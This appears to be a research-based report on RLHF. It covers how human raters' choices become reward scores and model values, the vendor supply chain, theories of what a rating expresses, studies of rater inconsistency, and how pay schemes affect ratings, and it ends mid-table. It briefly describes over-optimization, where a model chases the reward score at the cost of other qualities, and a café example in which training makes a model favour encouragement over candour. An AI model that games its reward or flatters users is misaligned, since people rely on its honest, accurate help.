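# How the pay and expertise of human raters shape what AI models learn from human feedback

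## How paid ratings become a model's values

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people to compare the chatbots' answers, then train their models to produce the kind of answer those people prefer. This method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers call the people who compare the answers annotators, labellers or AI trainers. In this report, "rater" means any of them.

RLHF usually comes after two other stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Coyne points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) that a pretrained model tends to reproduce whatever that text contained, including harmful and biased speech. Engineers then fine-tune the model on examples of good replies, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing it. RLHF then trains the model for qualities that nobody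 knows how to state as rules. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it works largely because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

Raters are paid to compare responses, so what the job pays, who gets it, and how supervisors check the work might affect the model. Whether these conditions can affect it depends on what happens to a rating after the rater makes it.

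### One rating

Suppose a user tells a model that she wants to leave a steady job to open a café, pastes in her budget, and asks for an opinion. The model produces two answers. The encouraging one praises the plan and lists some first steps. The critical one points out that the budget omits three months' rent before opening, so her savings would run out by spring. A rater reads both and picks one. He can see in seconds that the encouraging answer is friendlier, but checking the sums in the critical one takes minutes.

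The company keeps very little of the rater's judgment. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents a rating as four items: the prompt, the two answers, and a label of 0 or 1 for the preferred answer. Some companies ask for finer grades. Anthropic's early interface used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, though Lambert notes that the engineers still reduced the grades to a binary label for training. The label doesn't record why the rater chose an answer. It also only compares the two answers, so a model can learn from a pair in which both are wrong, provided one is less wrong.

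Most of the theory also assumes that each label is the honest preference of a person drawn at random. If 73% of people would prefer the encouraging answer, then a rater picks it with probability 0.73. Liu and colleagues remark that the field has relied on this assumption mostly without noticing. In their own model, a rater can weigh some pairs properly and choose at random between the answers in the rest.

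### From labels to a score

During training a model produces far more answers than anyone could pay people to read. Engineers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. It takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. The link between these numbers and the raters' choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

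$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$. It depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the encouraging answer scores 2 and the critical one scores 1, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

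Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labels. Each label widens or narrows the gap between the two scores, and the change is larger when the label was predicted to be less likely. If the predicted probability that a rater will choose the encouraging answer is 0.73, a vote for that answer widens the gap in proportion to 0.27, while a vote for the critical answer narrows it in proportion to 0.73. If 73 raters in 100 choose the encouraging answer, these changes cancel (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73) and the gap settles at 1. The gap therefore depends only on how often raters chose each answer, so it would be the same whether those 73 raters thought hard about the café or just liked the friendlier opening.

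In practice many pairs get only one label, so the reward model has to combine what it learns from similar prompts and answers. A single careless click hardly affects the result, but the model is trained to pick up patterns that recur across thousands of clicks, including habits that raters share.

### Training against the score

The language model now writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process can go too far: the model chases the score and gets worse at things the score does not cover, which Lambert describes under the name over-optimization. Engineers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The full objective is to choose the model $\pi$ that maximizes

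$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right] \; - \; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers the model writes. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and it is zero when the two agree. β sets how large the penalty is for moving away from the starting model.

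In the café example, suppose the starting model writes the encouraging answer (score 2) half the time and the critical answer (score 1) the other half.

| Share of encouraging answers | Average reward | KL | Total if β = 1 | Total if β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 73% | 1.73 | 0.11 | 1.62 | 1.72 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.93 |

With β at 1, the optimal model encourages 73% of the time, which happens to match the raters' split. With β at 0.1, it encourages more than 99.9% of the time, even though a quarter of the raters did not prefer encouragement.

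Direct preference optimization (DPO), a cheaper method that has become popular, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the rated pairs. The raters' choices still shape the model, and Coyne extends nearly all of his analysis to DPO. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production RLHF as an ongoing process in which companies keep updating the preference data and the reward models. Each round tends to need new ratings, because older models fail in different ways and companies want ratings of answers from the current family of models. Meta collected its ratings for Llama 2, a model from 2023, in 14 rounds.

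The café model's values have changed, in that it now puts encouragement ahead of candour when the two conflict. A model's values here are the trade-offs that show up in its answers, such as how much help it gives when helping carries some risk, how bluntly it corrects people, what tone it uses, and what position it takes on contested moral or political questions. A model can have values in this sense without believing or caring about anything.

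RLHF sets these trade-offs together. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies his book, a reward model's single score has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, as well as the rater's psychology and culture and the interface on the screen. An engineer who optimizes harder for a higher score therefore optimizes harder for all of these at once.

### From the AI company to the rater

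The rater who judged the café answers probably does not work for the company that built the model. AI companies typically buy ratings from data vendors, which recruit and manage the raters. Raters work for the vendor through an online platform that assigns tasks, and sometimes the vendor runs the platform itself. Liu and colleagues name Scale AI, Appen and Outlier as examples of data providers.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes a paragraph on the company's use of "data work platforms", whose workers choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic says it uses only platforms that share its belief in fair compensation, and that its procurement contracts include wellness standards for the workers. The wording suggests that the platforms pay the workers. The paragraph doesn't name the platforms or give rates of pay.

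Lambert, who commissioned human data while at the AI company Hugging Face, gives the fullest public account of how such a purchase works, though it is one practitioner's view of a secretive trade. Buyer and vendor first settle a contract, then agree on the instructions, which are long documents covering corner cases and priorities. A small contract might cost about $500,000 and deliver weekly batches over six weeks. The early weeks are for calibration, and the buyer can expect to discard a larger share of those batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week the data should visibly improve the model. Sometimes it doesn't, and because vendors schedule their workforce weeks or months ahead, the buyer may have to keep collecting ratings of answers from a model it no longer trusts. Lambert also reports that vendors have repeatedly failed to deliver what they promised until a customer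 threatened legal or financial action.

So the instructions come from the top of the chain. Raters apply them, and Lambert doesn't describe raters helping to write them. Coyne lists the other choices designers make: how many raters to use, what qualifications raters need, what form the answer takes, how to test whether ratings are valid, and what to do when raters disagree. He finds that technical reports often justify these choices only partially or not at all.

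Outsiders seldom see the instructions raters receive. OpenAI released the ones for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 and later deleted them, but Lambert recovered a copy and put it back online. OpenAI has since published a Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. Lambert complains that the steps from written specification to ratings to model behaviour remain largely unaudited. Readers of the Model Spec cannot tell whether raters followed anything like it.

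### How much training still rests on paid ratings

Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and none of the company disclosures discussed below gives a figure. We can at least identify the alternatives to paid ratings that companies now use.

Models learn mathematics and programming largely without human ratings, because a computer can check a sum or run a piece of code and engineers can reward the model for correct results. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, reports that developers working on reasoning and on agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) often skip preference tuning. It also says that preference tuning shapes a model's taste well but its correctness poorly.

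When answers can't be checked automatically, developers have several substitutes for the human rater. One is AI feedback, in which another model compares the answers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats constitutional AI, in which the judging model works from a written list of principles, as a prominent example. Developers also score answers against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that often come from specialists. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision in areas without checkable answers.

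Some teams buy no ratings. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, includes an RLHF stage with no new human annotation. Its developers downloaded an existing reward model and trained on the prompts, but not the human labels, from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons. Lambert says many new teams do something similar to avoid the trouble of collecting data. Human raters can still influence the resulting models, because a borrowed reward model carries over the judgements that went into it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that an AI judge may also pass on its own biases. If that judge was trained with RLHF, some of those biases may have come from raters.

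The largest companies still report using human preferences. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists "human-preference data" among the materials for the later stages of training, and Google (2026) repeats the phrase in a summary for European regulators. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the equivalent document for Claude Opus 5, lists preference data from reinforcement learning, synthetic data from other models, and feedback from users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It doesn't identify who produced the preference data, but hired workers probably produced some of it, given the system card's paragraph on them.

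The EU's AI Act requires these summaries, but they don't settle the matter. Anthropic's has separate headings for crawled web pages, licensed works, user data and synthetic data, but none for paid ratings. Ratings from a vendor might belong under private datasets from third parties, which Anthropic describes only as covering "diverse domains and content types". Disclosure of training data is generally poor. Through its *GPAI Training Transparency* project, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin has found 80 of the required summaries and believes that 46 models lack one. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives Google a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires its data.

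Ratings are even scarcer. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent public datasets come from Nvidia's HelpSteer project. Default contract terms often forbid buyers from releasing the data they buy.

Paid ratings probably make up a smaller share of all training than they once did, but that share is a poor measure of their influence on values. Their share has fallen most where a computer can check the answer, and no computer can check whether a would-be café owner needed encouragement or a warning. For questions like hers, the alternatives to human raters are written principles, rubrics and AI judges. Anthropic says its later training is meant to instill the values in Claude's constitution, which its own staff wrote. If that training works as intended, raters have less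 room to shift the result. It seems safest to treat paid ratings as one of several influences on a current model's values, with a weight that outsiders cannot measure. An experiment on a model that learned from human ratings alone may well overstate the effect the same ratings would have in a commercial system.

### The argument in four premises

Lambert observes that professional workforces now generate the datasets behind the most popular models, but he leaves open how the context of their workplace affects the data. One answer is that it distorts the data, and therefore the model, by creating a gap between the ratings people give and what those ratings are supposed to express. The argument for this answer has four premises.

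1. Pay and working conditions change the answers that raters give.
2. Those changes lean in a common direction. Coin tosses favour neither answer, and such random error shrinks as a company averages over more ratings. A shared habit of choosing the friendlier or longer answer is a systematic bias, and it stays however many ratings the company buys.
3. Training picks up the lean and strengthens it, so that it appears in the finished model's behaviour.
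4. The usual remedies do not remove it. Companies select their raters, hire people with credentials and check the work, and the lean has to survive all of that.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If low pay makes raters careless but their errors don't run in a shared direction, the company gets weaker data and a reward model with less certain predictions, but no particular slant in its values. If the errors do run in one direction but a routine check catches the slant before training begins, the model need not learn it. The premises also require different kinds of evidence. An experiment that varies raters' pay can support the first, and one that examines the direction of their errors can support the second. Testing the third requires a trained model. The fourth concerns what companies do with the ratings they buy, which is the part they disclose least.

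## What a rating is supposed to express

Calling a rating distorted requires some idea of what it should have been. That is easy to determine for an arithmetic problem, but not for much of what people ask chatbots.

Suppose a man writes that he has been married for eleven years and unhappy for the last four, and that he and his wife have two young children. He asks for a blunt answer on whether he should leave. One answer says that by his own account the marriage is over, and that he should plan to go. The other lists what he might weigh and suggests counselling, but leaves the decision to him. A rater picks the second, gentler answer because she believes that parents should stay together. Has she done her job badly?

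What a rating is supposed to express depends on the rater's job. Coyne finds three conceptions of that job in research on RLHF, and the researchers seldom say which one they hold.

### Three jobs for a rater

In the first of Coyne's models, which he calls extension, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case, so the rater should answer as the designers would. If the designers want the model to be candid with people who ask for candour, her choice is a mistake, and they have no reason to defer to it.

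In the evidence model, raters tell the designers something they don't already know. This might be a fact, such as whether the blunt answer is right about how courts usually settle custody. The rater's belief about parents has no bearing on custody law, so if she let it decide the matter, she made an error. But the designers might instead want to learn what a community thinks. Then her belief is exactly what they are after, and she should report it as she would to an opinion pollster. (If they asked her to predict what most people would prefer, she has to put it aside again.)

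In the authority model, raters decide how the system should behave. Designers follow their verdict because the raters have the authority to give it, whether or not it is likely to be correct. Coyne doesn't think a single rater has this authority. He argues that a group could gain it if its members were a random or representative sample of the public and the company agreed to be bound by their decisions. He compares such a group to a small legislature, and its members can vote for what they believe is right.

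| What raters are for | Is it a fault to pick the gentle answer out of conviction? | What designers should make of disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extending the designers' judgement | Yes, if the designers wanted candour | Treat it as noise |
| Giving evidence about a fact | Yes | Look for the answer that informed raters converge on |
| Giving evidence about a community's views | No, if she belongs to a representative sample | Record the split |
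| Deciding with authority | No | Settle it by a fair procedure, such as a majority vote |

Suppose a rater prefers the gentle answer but picks the blunt one because she guesses that the company wants candour. If raters are meant to extend the company's judgement, she has done well. If ratings are meant to record raters' own preferences, as in a poll, she has made the data less accurate. If they are meant to give raters a say in how the model behaves, as votes do in a legislature, she has given up her say.

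A rater who picks the gentle answer because it came first on the screen is harder to defend. The designers learn nothing from her choice about their own policy, custody law or public opinion. The case is less clear if raters are supposed to have authority over the answer, since elections count careless votes along with careful ones. But a company that wanted her decision still didn't get it. Haste and guesswork therefore distort ratings under any of these models of what a rating expresses, while a rater's moral or political slant does so only under some. Bad working conditions could plausibly cause the haste and guesswork, but the slant has more to do with who the rater is.

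Coyne thinks a company cannot combine the authority and extension models, because selecting and training raters to agree with the designers removes the independence that authority requires. Extension and evidence usually have different targets too, unless the designers only want to track the facts or public opinion. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. For example, a jury's verdict binds people partly because the jurors were chosen at random and partly because juries tend to get things right.

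He also warns about companies that claim to follow one model but actually follow another. A company might say that its chatbot reflects the public's judgement but remove raters who disagree with its own staff. The raters then appear responsible for a harmful answer, even though the company kept control.

Coyne would choose the model according to the question. He favours extension for matters of style, since a company has some right to decide how its product talks. He wants evidence about facts for the accuracy of a medication dose, and evidence about community standards for offensiveness. He would use authority for political controversies. The marriage question doesn't fit neatly under any of these, because it involves style in how blunt the answer is, facts about custody law, and whether a chatbot should tell a stranger to leave his wife, which reasonable people will go on disagreeing about.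 Coyne allows either extension or authority for disagreements of this last kind.

The usual preference label combines a rater's judgements of the tone, the facts and the ethics of divorce in a single choice. His remedy is to split the judgement into parts and collect each separately, with raters and instructions suited to it. This would cost more, and he concedes that someone would still have to decide how much each part counts.

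### Whose view the instructions ask for

Raters learn what their job is from their instructions, which Paul Röttger and others divided into two kinds in 2022. Prescriptive instructions ask raters to apply a given view, such as "If the user asks for a blunt opinion, prefer the answer that gives one." Descriptive instructions ask for the rater's own view, such as "Which answer do you prefer?" A rater who chooses a gentle answer when the user asked for a blunt one breaks the first instruction, but she can break the second only by misreporting her preference.

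Prescriptive instructions suit the extension model, while descriptive ones suit opinion polls and the authority model. Some academic projects have deliberately used descriptive instructions. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, gave their 1,500 participants no guidelines about what makes an answer good. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, told participants to score the harmfulness of requests by their own values and judgement. Neither kind of instruction is better in general, but problems arise when ratings collected under one are used as though they came from the other.

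Many instructions don't make clear whose standards raters should apply. Coyne gives the example of InstructGPT, whose raters had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". The designers wrote elsewhere that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, but the instruction doesn't say so. (Anthropic's team, in the same year, let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.) A conscientious rater could read InstructGPT's instruction as a request for company policy, for her own opinion or for her best guess at the public's. If raters read it differently, the company ends up with a mixture of all three. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why raters often agree so little.

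Even raters who agree about whose standards to use may disagree about what the words mean. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which questions whether ratings reflect real preferences at all, points out that "helpful" might mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. These raters could share values and still disagree about the marriage answers. Each would also give the same rating if asked again, so checking each rater's consistency would not reveal the problem.

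Miceli and colleagues have argued that clients' instructions shape labels more than raters' personal views do. If that holds for RLHF, a slant in the ratings may often have come from the company that bought them. On the extension model, a slant that the designers asked for isn't a distortion, though it may be wrong in other ways. Survey research makes a large effect of instructions plausible, since small changes in a question's wording can shift people's answers substantially. But Coyne lists the effect of instructions on raters among the things researchers still need to measure. The effect probably varies with the question, because it is easier for a company to write a rule about being blunt when asked than to specify how blunt is too blunt for a man with two young children.

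### Whether the rater has a preference at all

Descriptive instructions assume that the rater has a view to report. Survey researchers have doubted this about their own respondents for sixty years. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same people gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the correlation between their answers was so low that many respondents might as well have answered at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, given by people who have no opinion but want to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can dramatically change the spread of answers.

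The psychologist Paul Slovic described a less extreme problem in 1995. He argued that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever comes to mind. This would explain why people sometimes choose one option but score the rejected one higher when they rate each separately. It would also explain why a treatment attracts more people when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than a 10% death rate. A rater comparing answers to the unhappy husband might think first of the children and prefer the gentle one. The following week she might think first of his four bad years and, just as sincerely, prefer the blunt one.

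A constructed preference still carries some information, and the standard method can use it. If the rater would pick the gentle answer 75% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives that answer a score about 1.1 higher, which fairly summarizes a mild preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such ratings can be defensible. They object to training on non-attitudes, where there is no preference for the score to summarize, and on ratings that vary with something the model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the answers or a trivial difference in wording.

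Recent evidence suggests that the form of the question affects ratings of chatbot answers too. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) recruited 33 people through a graduate computer science course. Each person judged the same material in two separate rounds. In one round they scored single answers from 1 to 5, and in the other they saw two answers together and chose the better one or neither. Raters' choices matched the preferences implied by their own scores only 60% of the time, about as often as two different people agreed when judging the same pair in the same format (59%). Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one of the rounds, and the preference reversed in about 12% of cases. The instructions left "quality" undefined, so some raters may have changed their idea of it between rounds, which is roughly what Slovic's account would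 predict.

These raters could say that they had no preference, and they did so in 20% of the paired judgements. Paid raters don't always have that option, and Anthropic's early interface didn't offer it. A survey respondent can say "don't know" without losing anything, whereas a rater's job is to supply an answer. Even with an "unsure" button, she may worry about using it often, because a supervisor can't easily tell an honest "unsure" from one given without reading the pair. Ghafouri and colleagues advise companies to offer the option, to track how often raters use it, and not to penalize them for it.

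If a company forces a choice, each of those ties becomes a recorded preference. Raters who break ties at random add only random error. But if most raters choose the friendlier answer, the data becomes systematically biased toward friendliness, even though the raters had no preference.

### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing sets of ratings for signs of missing preferences. They could not use the common RLHF datasets because the same rater almost never judges the same thing twice in them.

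In PRISM, participants from 75 countries held live conversations with 21 models. At the start of each conversation, a participant saw up to four answers from different models and scored each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each score as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to the participant. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two answers at each later turn.

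The other was PluriHarms, in which 100 people in the United States scored the same 150 requests from 0 to 100. They judged the harm by imagining that an AI system gave a helpful and accurate reply to each request, but they saw no actual replies. So neither dataset closely resembles the paired choices that companies usually collect.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to measure how similar two texts were in meaning, then selected similar pairs that the same person had scored. They set a stricter cut-off for PRISM (0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical) than for PluriHarms (0.7), where nobody saw the same request twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more, about one standard deviation of the shifts in a single rater's scores.

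| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistent share for the median rater | 56.4% | 36.7% |

In the PRISM column, only 19.9% of all pairs were inconsistent, yet the median rater contradicted herself 56.4% of the time. A few very consistent raters might have supplied most of the pairs. But the median may instead come from a larger pool described in an appendix to the paper, where the same 0.9 cut-off gives 43,933 similar pairs instead of 683, and 54.9% of them are inconsistent. The size of that pool suggests that it includes different answers to the same prompt, which a good rater should score differently. The paper doesn't explain how the two pools relate, so neither 19.9% nor 56.4% is a safe estimate of how often raters contradict themselves.

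The PluriHarms figure has a clearer problem. The 673 pairs come from only seven pairs of requests, each scored by up to 100 people, and four of the seven were supposed to get different scores. For example, one request asks how a school records and shares its students' grades, while its partner asks what personal details the school keeps about them. Ghafouri and colleagues expected people to rate the second as more harmful, but they counted the ratings as inconsistent if someone scored it higher by 15 points or more. Across the four pairs, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings went in the direction the researchers thought correct.

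The other three pairs, which they judged to be the same request in different words, are a better test. For these, 70.8% of the scores were within 15 points of each other, but 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. In one pair, both requests asked how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and one person scored the first 100 and the second 0.

The averages for these pairs bear on the argument's second premise, that raters' errors lean in a common direction. One pair asked, in two ways, how to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses. Between the two versions, 22.2% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so the changes cancelled out. On the reactor pair, 24.2% changed their score that much, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Most of those changes went in one direction, so adding more raters would not have removed the gap.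 Two pairs are too few to show which pattern is typical. The reactor requests also may not have been equivalent, since only one researcher judged that they were, and a request to ignore alarms may sound more like sabotage than a request to maximize power.

The most vivid examples come from PRISM, where the researchers found 44 cases in which someone had given the same model's identical answer to an identical prompt two scores at least 15 points apart. One participant typed "Hello", got a standard greeting with an offer of help, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by their likely cause:

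- They called 25 of them (57%) non-attitudes, because nobody could plausibly have a preference about a stock greeting that covers the whole scale.
- They put 14 (32%) down to constructed preferences. The reply about Kanye West, for instance, could strike the same person as balanced one day and evasive the next.
- In 4 cases (9%) they suspected confusion or careless reading. One rater gave 47 and then 1 to an answer that only repeated the prompt.
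- They judged the last case to be a real but unsettled opinion, about an AI agreeing with a political statement.

### What the contradictions mean

This sorting needs some caution because the researchers used the type of content to help judge what people could plausibly have preferences about. It is therefore unsurprising that they classed all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They also examined only the contradictions. Without knowing how many repeated answers got the same score both times, we can't say how common any of these causes is.

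PRISM's design may also explain some of the contradictions. In the opening turn, participants scored several answers side by side, then talked to the model they had scored highest. A plain "Hi there!" might deserve 100 next to three failures but much less next to a livelier answer. In later turns, both answers came from one model and could have been identical, so some of the "repeated" ratings may have been given to two answers shown together. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider demands more of people than a simple comparison and adds some noise to each person's scores.

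Ghafouri and colleagues report that in PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored requests 13.2 points lower for harm, on average, than the more consistent half. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. If inconsistent raters tend to be lenient, their errors won't cancel out, and a model trained on everyone's ratings would learn to be more permissive than the consistent raters would like.

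But this measure of inconsistency compares a rater's scores for different requests on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, rather than for repeated or reworded requests. The researchers calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, then divided that by the variation they would expect in a small random sample of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores varied about as much within the theme as they would in a random sample.

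A strict rater can get a low ratio just because their scores reach the top of the scale. Suppose two people who never contradict themselves score three requests about violence and three about something milder. The strict rater gives the violent requests 100, 100 and 100, and the milder ones 40, 60 and 80. The lenient rater gives the violent requests 20, 40 and 60, and the milder ones 0, 0 and 0. On violence, the strict rater's ratio is 0 and the lenient rater's is about 0.6, so the lenient rater looks less consistent, even though the ratio divides by each rater's own variation. On the milder theme, the strict rater looks less consistent, because the lenient rater's scores are all at the bottom of the scale. This effect's contribution to the 13-point gap depends on how many of the themes are grave, and the paper reports no test of it.

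The measure also counts attentive raters as less consistent than raters who react only to the topic. Li and colleagues wrote their requests in graded versions, from harmless to plainly harmful, so two requests on the same theme may well deserve very different scores. A rater who notices the difference will give more varied scores, which the measure treats as inconsistency.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that leaving out the less consistent raters flips the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of requests. Their appendix describes a simulation that draws five raters at a time and takes a majority vote. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests (11%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 requests when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published figure appears to add the two counts together (28 of 150 is 18.7%). If so, the correct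 figure for leaving out the less consistent raters is 11%. Some verdicts would flip with any half of the raters, because Li and colleagues chose borderline requests. They aimed to put 64% of them in the middle three of eleven harm levels, where a few votes can change the majority.

None of this shows the effect on a model, because Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train one. They say it is still an open question whether filtering out or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

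The simplest objection to their reading is that these raters had preferences but weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the contradictions persist among people who passed attention checks and scored clear-cut items consistently, though they give no separate figures for this group. They add that the contradictions vary with wording and type of content, which pure carelessness wouldn't explain. They also found that demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. A company therefore couldn't use these characteristics to screen for it, but the finding doesn't show how hard the raters were trying.

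The point about content is their best reply, but it doesn't rule out inattention. When two requests asked about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart, far fewer than for the reactor or the app. Raters who clicked at random would have shown equally wide gaps on all three pairs, but raters who skimmed would not, because a glance is enough to see that a question about a banker's degree is harmless, while the reactor requests need proper reading. Bored people might also be especially careless with greetings, which made up a large share of the PRISM cases.

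An experiment that varied raters' pay and time could help separate the two explanations. More time and a reason to take care should make raters more consistent if they contradict themselves because they skim, but are unlikely to give them a preference about "Hi there!" if they have none. Neither dataset can settle this, because everyone in PRISM earned £9 an hour and everyone in PluriHarms earned $15.

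## How raters are paid and how pay changes their answers

Some commercial data vendors pay by the hour, as PRISM and PluriHarms did, and others pay by the task. They may also set time caps, pay bonuses for passing checks, refuse to pay for rejected work, and threaten to remove raters from the project. These terms can matter more to a rater than the headline rate.

Suppose the rater with the two café answers needs six minutes to check the sums in the critical answer, but could skim both answers and pick one in two minutes. At $2 a comparison, he earns $20 an hour by checking and $60 by skimming. If the vendor instead pays him $20 an hour, he earns the same either way. But if it counts at most four minutes per comparison, he earns only about $13 an hour by checking, and if it pays nothing for comparisons that run over, he earns nothing by checking.

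### By the task or by the hour

Mercor, a vendor that recruits professionals to train AI models, recommends hourly pay in *Incentive Structures*, its advice for buyers of ratings. The company sells hourly-paid work, so its criticisms of per-task pay deserve some scepticism. Mercor says that raters paid per task rush through the instructions, take shortcuts, do just enough to avoid discipline, and skip hard tasks in favour of short ones. A buyer could then end up with many ratings of easy pairs and few of the long answers where there is something to check.

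The first complaint follows from the arithmetic above, and an experiment gives it some support. In 2009, Mason and Watts found that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, did better work for less money when paid by quota (for a set amount of finished work) than when paid an equivalent piece rate.

Hourly pay removes the reason to rush, but Mercor concedes that it gives raters a reason to pad their hours. The company suggests watching for people who take unusually long, keeping raters happy, and hiring experts. It says experts are less likely to be dishonest for a little more money, but offers no evidence. Mercor takes a fixed percentage of what the raters earn, and it admits that this kind of contract can tempt a vendor to recommend people who are more qualified, and more expensive, than the job requires.

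There is little evidence that raters pad their hours, though vendors expect it. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Wall Street Journal story, reports that Mercor's contractors must install time-tracking software. Padding wastes the buyer's money but seems less harmful to the ratings than rushing, because a rater who spends ten minutes on the café answers has had time to find the missing rent.

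### Time caps, rejected work and removal

A time cap is meant to stop raters from padding their hours. Mercor lists it as an option but warns that it discourages raters from taking on complex tasks that would exceed the limit.

The Turkish news site bianet reports the experience of Victoria (not her real name), a communications expert on a project for a leading AI lab. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she got no pay for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce tripled at about the same time. Her billed hours fell from twenty a week to a total of three over her last two weeks, and she spent unpaid hours refreshing the screen in the hope of a new task. Bianet also reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to a $12.5 million settlement over complaints that included unpaid queue time.

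Scarce work could affect ratings by making raters rush or slow down, depending on how they are paid. Raters paid by the task have reason to finish quickly and get the next one, while those paid by the hour have reason to prolong the task they have. A strict time cap limits how long hourly raters can prolong a task, but they lose money on any pair that takes longer than the cap.

Buyers on Mechanical Turk can also reject work they consider poor, in which case they pay nothing for it and the worker's approval rating falls. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) tested the effect of this threat by asking workers to find spelling errors in an article with 20 planted ones. Some workers were guaranteed payment if they found at least one error. They found 1.5 fewer errors on average than workers without that guarantee, so fear of rejection seems to make people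 try harder.

Questions of tone and tact don't have right answers the way spelling does. When raters' pay depends on a reviewer accepting their judgements on such questions, their safest choice is the one the reviewer would have made, which is a problem for any company that wants the raters' own views.

Bonuses for passing checks reward raters for being careful, provided they can't tell which items are tests, but also for agreeing with whoever wrote the answer key.

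The harshest penalty is removal. Drawing on a New York Magazine report, the labour journalist Nolan writes in *An Existential Threat to Organized Labor's Ability to Help People* that Mercor's workers can lose access to work for any reason. People on Victoria's project told bianet they worried that one poorly rated task or a missed midnight update would end their contract. The guidelines kept changing, and team leaders seldom answered questions about them. Under those conditions, the safest rating is the one least likely to attract attention, whatever the rater thinks of the answers. That is an inference from the incentives. The interviews are good evidence that raters were afraid, but they include no ratings that could show whether fear changed their answers.

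Projects also end without warning. The 2026 article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, follows Katya, a former journalist who also uses a false name. Her first Mercor project stopped two days after she joined and was cancelled a few days later. The next offer came on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the introductory call. Because she had just lost a job, she accepted, and she worked until she could no longer stay awake. She evaluated users' conversations with chatbots, including whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate. Her hourly wage gave her no reason to skim the conversations, but she may have done so because she was exhausted.

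### What raters earn

Published rates for AI training work range from about $12 to $400 an hour. The Swedish business site Dagens PS collected many of them from Mercor's pages. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports others that Bloomberg found in recruiters' advertisements.

| Work | Hourly rate | Kind of figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple tasks | $12–25 | Mercor's figure, from Dagens PS |
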